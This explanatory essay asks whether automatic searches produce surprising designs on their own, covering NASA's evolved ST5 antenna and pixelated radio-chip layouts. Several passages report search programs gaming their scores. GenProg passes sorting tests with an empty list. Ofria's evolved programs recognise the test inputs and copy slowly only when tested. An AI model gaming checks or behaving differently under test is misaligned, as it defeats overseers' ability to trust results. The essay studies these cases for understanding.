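# Can evolutionary search and AI find weird solutions on their own?

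## How an automatic search can surprise the people who wrote it

In an automatic search, a computer program proposes candidate designs, scores each one, and uses the scores to propose better candidates. The process usually repeats many times without anyone looking at the designs in between. Since the 1990s, researchers have used such programs to design antennas, circuits, robots and physics experiments, to play board games, and to write algorithms. Some of the results looked wrong to specialists. NASA flew an antenna whose shape came from an evolutionary search, and in 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move (Move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol) that some players thought was the operator's mistake. Judging how much of such a result came from the program and how much from the people who set it up requires some knowledge of how the search works.

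### Two generations on paper

An evolutionary algorithm is the easiest search to follow by hand. It keeps a population of candidates, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this to horse breeding, where the breeder mates the fastest horses and hopes for faster foals. One of the paper's examples is a legged robot whose score, called "fitness" in evolutionary work, is the distance it walks before it falls.

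Suppose three numbers describe the robot's gait: the length of a step, the number of steps per second, and how far the body leans forward. A simulator, a program that predicts how a candidate would behave without anyone building it, simulates each robot walking for at most ten seconds. The score is the distance covered in metres. The search starts with four random gaits. The figures below are made up.

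| Generation | Gait | Step (cm) | Steps per second | Lean | Seconds on its feet | Score (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 1.0 | 0° | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1 | B | 40 | 1.5 | 5° | 5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | C | 60 | 2.0 | 0° | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | D | 30 | 1.0 | 10° | 8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | B (kept) | 40 | 1.5 | 5° | 5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | D (kept) | 30 | 1.0 | 10° | 8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | E (copy of B) | 40 | 1.5 | 12° | 7 | 4.2 |
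| 2 | F (copy of D) | 25 | 1.0 | 10° | 8 | 2.0 |

After the first generation, the program keeps the two best gaits, B and D, and deletes A and C. It copies each survivor and changes one number in the copy at random, so E is B with more lean and F is D with a shorter step. Then it scores E and F, keeps the best two of the four, which are now E and B, and repeats the process. In one round, the best score has risen from 3.0 to 4.2 metres and the average from 2.15 to 2.9. Real runs use bigger populations, can last hundreds of generations, and often combine two parents.

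A random change produced the twelve-degree lean and the selection rule kept it, without anyone choosing it. Gait A was the only one that kept the robot upright for the full ten seconds, but the program deleted it in the first round because the score measured only distance. An engineer who wanted a steady robot would have kept A.

Reinforcement learning runs a similar loop over behaviour, but usually with one system instead of a population. The system, typically a neural network, tries one action after another and collects a score (a "reward") along the way. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a household robot that gains points for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses points for breaking it. After a batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that the actions that led to high totals become more likely. The result is a policy,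 a rule for what to do in each situation. Because a policy is judged by its total over the whole sequence, the best one can include actions that look bad or even lose points at the time.

In inverse design, the designer specifies the desired performance, for example that a fleck of glass should send red light left and blue light right, and a program computes a structure that delivers it. Many versions don't need to try changes at random, because the simulator's equations also give, for every point in the structure, whether adding a little material there would raise or lower the design's score. The program can then alter thousands of points at once, each in the direction that helps. Other versions replace the slow simulator with an emulator, a neural network trained to approximate it quickly, and can therefore test far more candidates.

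A newer variant of the evolutionary loop uses a language model to make the changes. In the searches that Dharna and colleagues describe, the model takes a promising candidate, usually a piece of code, and writes an altered copy, so the changes are no longer blind. Scoring and selection work as before.

### What people supply

All of these searches need five things from people before they can start:

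- The goal, which is what people actually want. In the example, that is a robot that walks well.
- The score, which is the number the search tries to raise. Where it measures something other than the goal, it is a proxy.
- The representation, which is the form in which the program writes candidates down. Three numbers can describe a slow shuffle or a fast lurch. They cannot describe a robot with six legs, or one that rolls.
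- The simulator, whose errors can end up inside the winning design. (For a game like Go the simulator is just the rules, and has no errors.)
- The computing budget, which decides whether the program tries eight gaits or eight billion.

The search itself generates the candidates and ranks them by score. GenProg, for example, is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty software by editing it, and its score is the number of tests that the edited software passes. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers at MIT Lincoln Lab gave it a broken sorting program, along with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The search found this solution using a goal (sort these numbers), a score (nothing out of order) and a representation loose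 enough to allow almost any edit, all of which people had supplied.

We can then say a search finds a solution "on its own" if nobody steers the design once those five things are in place. The program need not have picked its own problem, and people may still have done most of the work by choosing a good representation.

People seldom leave the five things unchanged for long, though. After the empty list and some similar episodes, the GenProg researchers changed the score or ruled out certain behaviour, and eventually got properly repaired programs. Lehman and colleagues add that scientific articles by convention report the final successful experiment as if it had been the only one. By making such changes, people steer the search between runs instead of during them, so a design from an untouched run can still owe a good deal to the failed runs before it.

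### What counts as weird

Under the standard definition in psychology, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in 2012, something is creative if it is both original and effective. Lehman and colleagues adopt this definition for evolutionary search. A weird solution meets both conditions, since it is a candidate that scores well but has a form or method that practitioners did not expect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023) distinguishes ideas that are new to their maker from ideas that are new in history. Newton's calculus would count as creative even if Leibniz had invented it first, because Newton didn't copy it. An automatic search can also rediscover a known idea independently. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which programs trained to influence how their opponents learn found zero-determinant extortion, a strategy for repeated games.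 The programs had no prior knowledge of the strategy, and it surprised the researchers even though human theorists had identified it about a decade earlier.

Surprise is a better test of weirdness than either kind of newness. Nearly everything a new program produces is new to that program, and few people can check all of history. The philosopher Margaret Boden makes surprise a third condition of creativity, and Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) point out in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that most patent laws contain a working version of it: an invention must not be obvious to someone ordinarily skilled in the field. The same standard works well for weirdness. If such people would have come up with a solution themselves, it isn't weird, however clever the program that found it.

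A design can be "effective" by its score without being effective for its goal. Christian Gagné and colleagues used digital evolution to design a lens system, and the result beat two families of designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal by a factor of two. It met the formal specification, but Lehman and colleagues report that one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The design is a weird solution by the definition above, since it scores well and no optician would have drawn it, but it is useless. Whether a weird solution is useful to anyone therefore has to be judged separately in each case.

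Boden also sorts creativity by how it treats the existing rules of a field. People can combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, explore what the rules already permit, or change the rules to make previously unthinkable ideas possible. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that agents built on language models can combine and explore but not change the rules, because these models draw on the patterns of human language. A search with a fixed representation may be even more limited, since it can only propose what the representation can express, but that often includes designs that people in the field would not usually consider. If engineers only draw symmetrical brackets and the representation allows any arrangement of metal, a program can produce a bracket that breaks the engineers' rules while still following its own. Much of the apparent rule-breaking by search programs is probably of this kind.

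Philosophers disagree about whether any of this deserves the word "creative". *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) observes that the standard definition lets any agent count as creative, whatever process led to the product. Many philosophers also require intention. Elliot Paul and Dustin Stokes, for instance, argue that calling someone creative praises them, and that praise is out of place without responsibility. Runco himself proposed in 2023 that "artificial creativity" may be the best name for what AI produces, since the output can be original and effective but lack authenticity and intention. Calling a solution weird doesn't praise anyone, and whether it works doesn't depend on who deserves the credit, so that dispute can stay open.

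### Why the author doesn't see it coming

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". This view seems natural because a program is a list of exact instructions, all written by somebody, and it is hard to see how it could produce anything its author did not put in.

Lehman and colleagues, who define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the observer expected, answer with a well-known result from theoretical computer science: for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. That's true, but it is more than the case needs. A search with a fixed budget always stops, and a very patient person with the code and the list of random numbers could in principle work out the winner with a pencil. The trouble is that working it out with a pencil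 *is* the search. Take a metal plate divided into a grid of ten squares by ten, each square either filled or empty. One sentence describes that representation, and it contains 2<sup>100</sup> different plates, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. The author of the program knows how to score any one of them. Which plates score well is a further fact, and the author has no way of reading it off the scoring rule. (The rules of chess fit on a page or two and don't reveal the best opening.)

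An author's unstated assumptions can also cause surprises. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn, within a single simulated lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. They reassigned the edible objects at random in each generation so that networks could not inherit the answer. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of the sensory input, yet they still ate the right things. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network only had to treat each item as the opposite of the last. Randomising the order solved the problem.

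Described that way, the mistake sounds obvious. But people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this bias, and argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That is true up to a point, but some of the stories in their collection date back to the early 1990s, and people can remember a surprise as bigger than it was just as easily as smaller.

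Better evidence comes from experiments whose design shows what the researcher expected. Charles Ofria was studying populations of self-copying programs and wanted to stop their copying speed from rising. He set the system to pause at every mutation, test the mutant in isolation, and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent. After a while the speed rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs that passed it stopped copying when they received those inputs. Ofria plainly did not expect this, since he had built the filter to prevent it.

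### When the goal is the unusual part

In these cases, the search found an odd way to reach an ordinary goal. Goals can also be unconventional, and such goals differ in what people can't supply for them.

Some goals are odd but easy to score. Suppose a town wants a footbridge that hums a low A whenever the wind blows at thirty kilometres an hour. No handbook covers this, but a simulator can predict the pitch, and the score is how close that pitch comes to 110 hertz. People can supply all five things the search needs, and it runs just as it would for the lightest possible bridge.

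People can recognise other goals on sight but can't write a formula for scoring them. A potter who wants a teapot that looks embarrassed, for example, will know it when it appears. The search loop can't score such candidates unless a person judges the teapots one by one or a measurable proxy replaces that person's judgement, with the usual risks.

Some goals have not yet occurred to anyone. In 1850, for example, nobody could have asked for a more pleasant ringtone. People can't give a program a goal like that, or a way to score results against it. Yet most of the value may lie in such goals. Franceschelli and Musolesi quote Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld's remark that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution". If that is right, a program that only solves problems people have set leaves the larger part of the job to people. Dharna and colleagues go further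 and suggest that sticking to a predefined objective, even a carefully specified one, may make it harder to find things nobody could have specified.

### Two collections of first-hand accounts

For decades, researchers shared stories like Ofria's mostly by word of mouth at conferences. They left them out of their articles, partly because surprise is subjective and partly because the surprise was usually a nuisance that they fixed before continuing the experiment. Two large collections have since recorded some of these stories.

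*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* appeared as a preprint in 2018 and in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. Its organisers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, received over 90 submissions, and chose 32 accounts for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The accounts cover the work of more than 50 researchers, and everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. They fall roughly into four groups: scores that failed to capture the goal, bugs that the search exploited, results that exceeded what the experimenter thought possible, and results that resembled something in nature.

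The sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (August 2026), extends the idea from evolutionary algorithms to the rest of machine learning, with 26 accounts of work by over 100 researchers. Sixteen are new, and the other ten come from sources such as interviews, blog posts and papers. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped organise both papers. For the sequel, Dharna and colleagues asked for stories on social media and in their own networks, and wrote directly to researchers who they thought might have one, including some who had told them one over drinks at a conference. This time, contributors were credited by name rather than as co-authors. The collection focuses on behaviour that turned up while people were trying to do something else, and mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or threaten someone.

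Most of the accounts are first-hand, and the organisers of both collections checked them. One well-documented case of a competent programmer being surprised by their own program would be enough to show that this can happen. Dozens of cases from different laboratories, using different methods, make it hard to blame one peculiar program or one careless team.

Such surprises may well be common. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception", and Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour commonplace in modern AI. But the collections can't establish how often it happens, because nobody has counted the total number of experiments. If the 90 or so submissions to the first collection came out of 900 experiments, about one in ten produced a story worth sending, but if they came out of 90,000, only one in a thousand did.

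The collections could overstate or understate how common surprise is. The organisers asked only for surprises and then picked the best submissions, which makes surprise look more frequent and more striking than it is. But the collections also leave out surprises that researchers fixed as bugs and forgot. The mix of stories is skewed too. The 2026 call asked for surprising behaviour "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", so the many loophole stories in that collection are little evidence of whether searches more often exploit a loophole or make a discovery. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey to measure how often practitioners experience surprise. It would still rely on people's own reports, but it could include those who have no story to tell.

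## NASA's evolved spacecraft antenna

On 22 March 2006 NASA launched Space Technology 5 (ST5), three satellites about half a metre across that spent three months measuring how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings. They carried a radio antenna made of a single wire, bent at angles that follow no visible pattern. An evolutionary algorithm produced the bends. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, call it the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The engineers published their requirements, scoring formula and measurements, so this case, unlike most anecdotes, has enough detail to separate the program's share of the design from theirs.

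### What the mission needed

NASA first planned an orbit reaching about 35,000 kilometres above the Earth, from which the satellites would exchange signals with a 34-metre dish on the ground. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) specifies that the antenna needed a gain of at least 0 dBic in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from straight up, all the way round. A gain of 0 dBic equals the signal strength of an imaginary antenna that spreads the same power evenly in all directions as a circularly polarised wave (one whose electric field turns like a corkscrew).

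It had to do this at two frequencies, 8,470 megahertz for sending and about 7,209 for receiving, without reflecting much of the power back down the cable. Engineers measure this reflection by the voltage standing wave ratio, or VSWR, where 1 means no reflection. The limits were 1.2 for sending and 1.5 for receiving, or about 1% and 4% of the power reflected. The antenna also had to weigh under 165 grams and fit in a cylinder six inches tall and wide.

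Covering so much sky over so wide a range of frequencies is hard. The Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University held the antenna contract and designed a quadrifilar helix (four wires wound around a common axis) using human expertise and ordinary design software. The evolutionary group, based mainly at NASA's Ames Research Center, worked independently at the same time.

### Instructions that bend a wire

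The group limited the program to antennas with four identical wire arms, each a quarter-turn from the next. They based this choice on the experience of Derek Linden, who had written a doctoral thesis on evolving wire antennas in 1997. The program only had to design one arm, and the computer copied it to make the other three.

The designers described the arm as a short program in a language modelled on LOGO, which children use to steer a drawing "turtle" around a screen. Of its four commands, "forward" adds a straight piece of wire of a given length and thickness, and the other three turn the direction of travel about the x, y or z axis. Every arm starts with an upright wire 0.4 centimetres long. Turning 30 degrees about the vertical and going forward one centimetre, for example, adds the next piece. The commands can branch, which forks the wire. The language can describe an enormous number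 of crooked wires, but not dishes, flat sheets of metal or antennas with three arms.

The group scored each candidate with the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, a standard program that calculates the currents in a wire and the waves they send out. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, too large to simulate quickly for every candidate, so during the search they modeled the antenna on an infinite metal plane. They later checked the good designs on a plate with the size and shape of the satellite's top.

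The first algorithm used a population of 200 antennas. A second algorithm described unbranched arms by the coordinates of their corners. It used a population of 50 and stopped after 100 generations, or sooner if the scores stopped improving. According to a NASA release carried by SpaceNews, the first design took about ten hours of computing.

### The scoring formula

For the branching antennas, the score was three terms multiplied together, and the search tried to make it as *small* as possible:

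score = VSWR term × gain term × outlier term

- The VSWR term is the product of the sending and receiving VSWR, after an adjustment to each. Anything below 1.1 counts as 1.1, so there is no reward for going lower. Above 1.15 for sending, or 1.25 for receiving, the formula adds twice the excess. A receiving VSWR of 1.5, exactly on the mission's limit, therefore counts as 2.0.
- The gain term starts at 1. The program checks the gain every five degrees around the sky, from 40 to 90 degrees from straight up, which makes 792 directions. Wherever the gain is under 0.5 dBic, it adds a tenth of the shortfall.
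- The outlier term also starts at 1, and grows by 0.1 for every direction in which the gain is below roughly zero.

A flawless antenna scores 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 1 = 1.21. If another antenna is just as good except in ten of the 792 directions, where its gain is −0.5 dBic, it is 1 decibel short in each of those ten. This raises both the gain term and the outlier term from 1 to 2, which quadruples the score to 4.84.

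The mission required a gain of 0 dBic, and the group aimed for 0.5 to leave a margin for errors in the simulator. To allow for manufacturing errors as well, they had the program score each antenna several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and keep the worst score. An antenna that worked only if bent perfectly would therefore score badly. As a side effect, antennas evolved this way tended to work over a broader range of frequencies.

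### A new orbit and a second antenna

The best branching antenna, ST5-3-10, met the required gain pattern when the group measured it in an anechoic chamber (a room whose walls absorb radio waves) at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Its measured VSWR was slightly over the limit, which Lohn and colleagues attributed to a mismatch in the test equipment. The antenna was going through its flight tests when the mission changed. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2005) explain in *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* that NASA switched to a different launch vehicle, which would put the satellites in a much lower orbit. In that orbit the ground station could be almost overhead, so the antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic between straight up and 40 degrees from vertical.

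ST5-3-10 could not send a signal straight up, and neither could any other design that its representation allowed. When four identical arms are spaced evenly around a vertical axis, the waves they send straight up cancel out. More generations or a bigger computer would not have helped. The engineers recognised the problem and changed the representation to a single arm. They also ruled out forks, because they had struggled to build the forked antennas accurately enough.

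The team then rewrote the score, according to a 2006 paper by Linden, Hornby and colleagues. The new gain term had a separate target and weight for each angle. The target was 2 dBic within 80 degrees of vertical and −3 dBic beyond that. If the gain fell more than 2 decibels below its target, each further decibel was penalized three times as heavily. At the higher of the two frequencies, the weights rose from 0.4 near the vertical to 4.0 at 70 degrees, then dropped to 0.2 at the horizon. The satellites would spin at about 40 turns a minute, so uneven gain around the antenna would make the signal fluctuate. The team therefore replaced the outlier term with one for smoothness around the circle.

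The mission's requirement was the same at 50 degrees as at 70, so the peak at 70 did not come from the specification and was presumably the engineers' own judgement of where the search needed help. This steering between runs determined whether there would be a usable antenna, but the program still found the bends once the group had made the changes. In less than a month they had evolved and built a new antenna, ST5-33-142-7. It passed its test in the same chamber at Goddard, and NASA flew it.

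### Against the contractor's helix

Each satellite needed two antennas, one on top and one underneath, so the group measured them in pairs on a mock-up of the satellite. Two of the contractor's helices achieved 38% efficiency, a helix paired with an evolved antenna achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. Unlike the helix, the evolved design needed no phasing circuit. Linden and colleagues estimated that the evolved antenna took about three person-months of work and the helix about five.

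Hornby and colleagues are right that the evolved antennas outperformed the hand-designed one in the tests, but those figures somewhat overstate the advantage because the two teams designed for different gain patterns. Besides the required pattern, the original specification included a "desired" one, with gain rising to 4 dBic at 90 degrees. Mission managers were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to the desired pattern, and the contractor built the helix for it. The evolutionary group designed for the required pattern and ignored the desired one. Each team did well against the pattern it had chosen. The orbit changed afterwards, and Linden and colleagues mention no new helix for the new orbit.

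The problem also suited an automatic search unusually well. Physicists have known the equations for radio waves since the nineteenth century, and a computer can solve them for a bare wire accurately enough to trust. The mission's requirements were already a list of numbers. Once the search had finished, the group could bend a piece of wire, test it in a chamber and quickly check whether the simulator had been right. Linden and colleagues describe the method as automating "cut-and-try engineering", with millions of simulated tries in place of a few physical ones.

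### Was the shape out of human reach?

Lohn and colleagues wrote that ST5-3-10 had an organic-looking structure that expert designers "would likely not produce", which makes it a weird solution in the sense used here. Their claim is plausible because, as Linden and Altshuler (1999) pointed out, designers usually keep antennas simple, and often symmetrical, so that they can understand and analyse them, even though simulators can handle much messier shapes. Stearns (2025), in *The Best Shape for a Wire Antennas*, a talk to a radio amateurs' society, lists geometry and the way the wires connect among the things that wire antenna designers often don't consider.

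Nobody gave a human team the second specification and a month to meet it, so the result doesn't show that people couldn't have built an antenna to do the job. Much of the antenna's strangeness also came from the way the program represented designs. The same group evolved an antenna element for a NASA communications satellite, TDRS-C, using a program that could only adjust the sizes and spacings of crossed rods along a pole, as in a rooftop television aerial. The resulting design met two specifications at once, which simplified the satellite, but it had the familiar form of a Yagi antenna because the program couldn't produce any other form.

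Some antenna engineers think shapes like the ST5 wire are a mistake. Hansen and Collin's *Small Antenna Handbook* (2011) puts "random segment antennas" in a chapter called *Pathological Antennas*, among devices whose claimed performance typically violates the laws of physics. Hansen and Collin argue that when pieces of wire point in all directions, the sideways currents tend to cancel, and the rest can radiate waves of the wrong polarisation. They add that a longer wire wastes more power as heat, and that such antennas usually work only over a narrow range of frequencies. They end with a line they credit to Linda Whittaker, "Do not confuse inexperience with creativity." A reader copied their main passage into *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms*, an April 2025 Hacker News discussion of the NASA work.

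Most of this does not apply to the ST5 antenna. Hansen and Collin write about fitting a long wire into a small volume. ST5 transmitted at a wavelength of 3.5 centimetres, so the cylinder NASA allowed was more than four wavelengths tall and had enough room for the wire. The specification also addressed the faults they list. The gain figure counted only waves of the correct polarisation, a gain measured in a chamber already accounts for power lost as heat, and the two frequencies were about 16% apart.

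The critics have better evidence for truly small antennas. High Frequency Electronics' *Antenna Behavior* (2006) summarises a modelling study by Steven Best that compared small antennas with zigzag, helical and fractal arms. Antennas with the same height, volume and resonant frequency performed about equally well, regardless of the wire's length or shape. Searching for better shapes can therefore do little to improve antennas of this kind.

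One of the engineers on Hacker News raised a different problem, that every antenna is good at one thing at the expense of something else, and papers on evolved antennas never mention the "something elses". One of these for ST5-3-10 was that it sent nothing straight up. Its score didn't measure that direction, and this wasn't a problem until the orbit changed. Another commenter argued that a 2% improvement isn't worth an odd shape when more transmitter power is usually cheaper. That's fair for a hobbyist on the ground, but a 25-kilogram satellite running on solar panels has little power to spare, and the gap that Linden and colleagues measured was far bigger than 2%. The first engineer also asked how anyone would check that every bend was right. The NASA group had worried about that too, so it made random changes during scoring and banned forks.

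A more direct test gives a search a problem that people already solve well. In *Human-vs Machine Design of Antennas*, Pollini, Zucchi and Vecchi (2024) of the Politecnico di Torino did this with the patch antenna, a flat piece of metal above a metal plane that most antenna textbooks cover. Their reference design was a square patch with its feed point in the best position. They then divided a rectangle larger than the patch into hexagonal pixels and used an evolutionary algorithm to choose which were metal and which were empty. They scored each design by dividing its effective area for capturing radio waves, after losses from reflection, by the area of the rectangle that the metal occupied.

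At first the search produced only what Pollini and colleagues call "dendritic" shapes, with many branches and disconnected pieces, and these all scored worse than the plain square patch. The score jumped past the square's when the metal shrank to fit inside the square's outline, and the algorithm then improved the design further by removing more pixels. So, at least in simulation, the textbook square was not the best possible design by this score, but it was close to a better one.

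An odd shape can therefore be a sign that a search hasn't finished. The Torino result doesn't show that this was true of the ST5 wire, which was designed for a different purpose and passed its measurements. But those measurements don't show that every bend was necessary. Straightening the bends one at a time in the simulator would test that.

### Evolved antennas since

For ST5, people worked out what gain pattern the mission needed, and the program matched it. Rolla, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Optimized Antennas for Science Applications Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, skip that step and score each antenna in proportion to the fraction of simulated neutrinos it detects. Their antennas are for the Askaryan Radio Array, which detects the radio pulses that very energetic neutrinos cause in Antarctic ice. The program builds each candidate from up to seven cylinders, cones and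 spheres, which must fit down a 15-centimetre borehole. One simulator calculates the antenna's gain at 37 frequencies, and a second then sends 1.2 million simulated neutrinos through the ice to find the fraction that the antenna detects.

A score like this is closer to what the physicists want, but it is slow to compute and noisy. Scoring one candidate took about five minutes on as many as 200 processors. Late in the run, the best antennas had such close scores that chance could decide which ranked first, so the group raised the number of simulated neutrinos to 3 million to tell them apart. They stopped after about 10,000 candidates, and the best had a higher simulated sensitivity than the antenna now in use.

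The collaboration has since turned its code into a general library, described in *ECLIPSE* (Foreback, Weiler and colleagues, 2026). The library keeps the design, the simulator and the evolutionary algorithm in separate modules, so physicists can plug in simulators they already trust. The group tried it on a directional antenna and on the shape of a small satellite that needs low drag in the thin air of a very low orbit. Each result comes from the first run that worked, with no tuning beyond the group's initial guesses, partly because the simulations needed a lot of computation and partly to avoid picking a lucky result. Unusually, this also meant that nobody adjusted the search between runs. In simulation, the antennas from that one run were roughly as sensitive to direction as a pair of conventional antennas is expected to be when working together, which could save the cost of the second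 antenna.

Amateurs can now try this too. In February 2026 Hackaday reported on a hobbyist called Janne, who had almost no experience of antenna design. Janne took a simulator written for designing tiny optical structures, had language models write most of the code to adapt it to radio, and ran it on graphics processors. The program produced odd, blocky patterns for printed circuit boards. Janne had a few made, and their performance was unimpressive but roughly as predicted.

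One Hackaday reader suggested that the boards might be "glorified 50 ohm loads", meaning resistors, which reflect almost no power because they turn it all into heat. Another replied that the score had also penalised low radiation efficiency. The boards behaved roughly as predicted, so the main problem was probably in the score, the representation or the search itself rather than in the simulator. Janne almost certainly had more computing power than the NASA group did in 2003, but lacked their experience in deciding which shapes to let the program try and in seeing why a whole family of shapes could never work.

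## Radio chips that look like random patterns

Phones, car radars and satellite links contain chips that send and receive radio signals. Besides transistors, these chips contain pieces of metal called passives, which carry signals between transistors, combine them or filter out unwanted frequencies, all without amplifying anything. At high frequencies, how well a passive works depends on its exact shape, as it did for the bent wire on NASA's ST5 satellites. Engineers normally start from a few standard shapes, such as spirals and straight lines, then simulate and adjust. Yang (2025), in *AI-Enabled Design of mm-Wave & Sub-THz Frequency Chips*, says this can take from a few weeks to several months.

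In December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a method in *Nature Communications* for designing radio chips without the standard shapes. They divide a patch of the chip into square pixels, each either metal or empty, and use a search to choose which pixels are metal. The results look like QR codes, and Sengupta has said that humans "cannot really understand them".

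### From pixels to a working chip

*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the group went about it:

1. They fixed the grid. Each pixel is 20 micrometres wide, so a patch 200 micrometres across is a 10 by 10 grid and one 500 micrometres across is 25 by 25.
2. They produced a large set of example layouts and used an electromagnetic simulator to calculate how each one responds to radio waves. The main output is a table of scattering parameters. These give, at each frequency, how much of a wave entering at one connection (a "port") bounces back and how much comes out at the others.
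3. They trained an emulator, here a neural network of the type that recognises images, to predict those numbers from a picture of the layout. Each grid size has its own emulator.
4. They ran an evolutionary algorithm on 4,000 layouts at a time, starting with random ones. The score was how close a layout's predicted numbers came to the target.
5. They had some of the winners manufactured, and measured them.

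Without the emulator, a search like this would be impractically slow. A 16 by 16 grid has 256 pixels and therefore 2<sup>256</sup> possible layouts, about 1.2 × 10<sup>77</sup>. Scoring 100,000 of them takes 100 seconds with the emulator, at a millisecond each. With full simulations, at a reasonable estimate of ten minutes each, it takes a million minutes, or almost two years. A search of that size covers only about one layout in 10<sup>72</sup>, so it depends on good layouts having neighbours that are nearly as good.

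Training the emulator still requires slow simulations. For a related project on antennas with a 12 by 12 grid, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta (2024), in *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, ran 300,000 quick, rough simulations and 128,000 accurate ones. At ten minutes each, the accurate ones alone would take one computer nearly two and a half years. But many computers can share that work, and the finished emulator can then score any number of later designs on the same grid. Their emulator scored about 4,000 antennas in under a second, and a search of 100 generations, or about 400,000 antennas, took about two minutes.

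*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* says the method designed a 300-micrometre patch in about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. The 21 days is probably the time for a search with an ordinary simulator, not for a human engineer, since SciTechDaily's *AI's Strange Chip Designs Are Faster, Smarter, and Game-Changing* (2025), which carries Princeton's announcement, contrasts minutes for the new method with weeks for "conventional algorithms". The six minutes presumably don't include the time spent building and training the emulator.

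A search can also favour layouts that the emulator wrongly rates as good, because it chooses layouts by their predicted performance. *Survival of the Fastest* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes an open-source version of the method with two features that should reduce this problem. The search gives a better score to layouts on which several emulators agree, and the program runs extra real simulations in the most important parts of the design space and uses the results for training. The thesis began with 40,000 random layouts of 25 by 25 pixels, and its program can produce a design with up to four ports in under a minute.

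The manufactured chips from the *Nature Communications* paper performed much as the emulator had predicted. People chose the size of the patch, the pixels, the position of the ports and the target numbers, and the search produced the pattern of metal.

### Letting the search choose the circuit too

A radio chip also needs a circuit, which is defined by its number of amplification stages, the sizes of its transistors and how they are connected. The Princeton group next used reinforcement learning to design this circuit. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) describes a system in which a trained program picks the arrangement of the circuit and the values of its parts, and inverse design then draws the metal that connects them. An engineer enters a specification and gets back a layout file that a factory can use. Zhou, Karahan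 and colleagues (2025) applied this combination to amplifiers between 30 and 120 gigahertz in *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs*. The group has also had chips manufactured and measured.

Sengupta described the work for a wider audience in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2026. In *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, Toohey (2026) reports that Sengupta compared the training to that of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself without studying human games. The group now also has a diffusion model (the type of neural network used in many image generators) that produces a layout ready for manufacture in about six minutes.

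The comparison with Go is fair in one respect, since nobody gives the program human layouts to copy. But the result of a Go game is certain, whereas a program that designs amplifiers can only predict how a chip will perform until someone makes it.

### Several layers and no emulator

The Princeton patches use a single layer of metal, while a modern chip can have up to two dozen. Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California (USC) can search up to seven layers at once with the current version of their method, according to USC's own article, *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026).

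Adding layers rapidly increases the number of possible layouts. *Algorithmic Design and Optimization of On-Chip Multilayered Pixelated Passive Networks* (Chenna and Hashemi, 2025) describes networks with three metal layers joined by two layers of vias, which are vertical connectors. A via can only go where there is metal directly above and below it, which leaves 13 ways to fill each spot on the grid, compared with two for a single layer. A 16 by 16 grid therefore has 13<sup>256</sup> layouts, or about 10<sup>285</sup>. A multilayer layout also takes 10 to 20 times as long to simulate as a single-layer one of the same area. Chenna told Gruet that producing enough training data for an emulator would take several decades.

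So their program runs a full simulation of every candidate. In its basic form, it starts from a simple layout, flips a pixel at random and simulates the result. It keeps the change if the score improves and undoes it otherwise. To use their computers better, Chenna and Hashemi test 4 to 12 altered copies at a time, each with up to ten flipped pixels, and keep the best. Small changes like these are good for refining a layout but bad for finding a completely different one, so the researchers may first run a broader search, in which fewer than 15 candidates gradually move towards the best layouts found so far.

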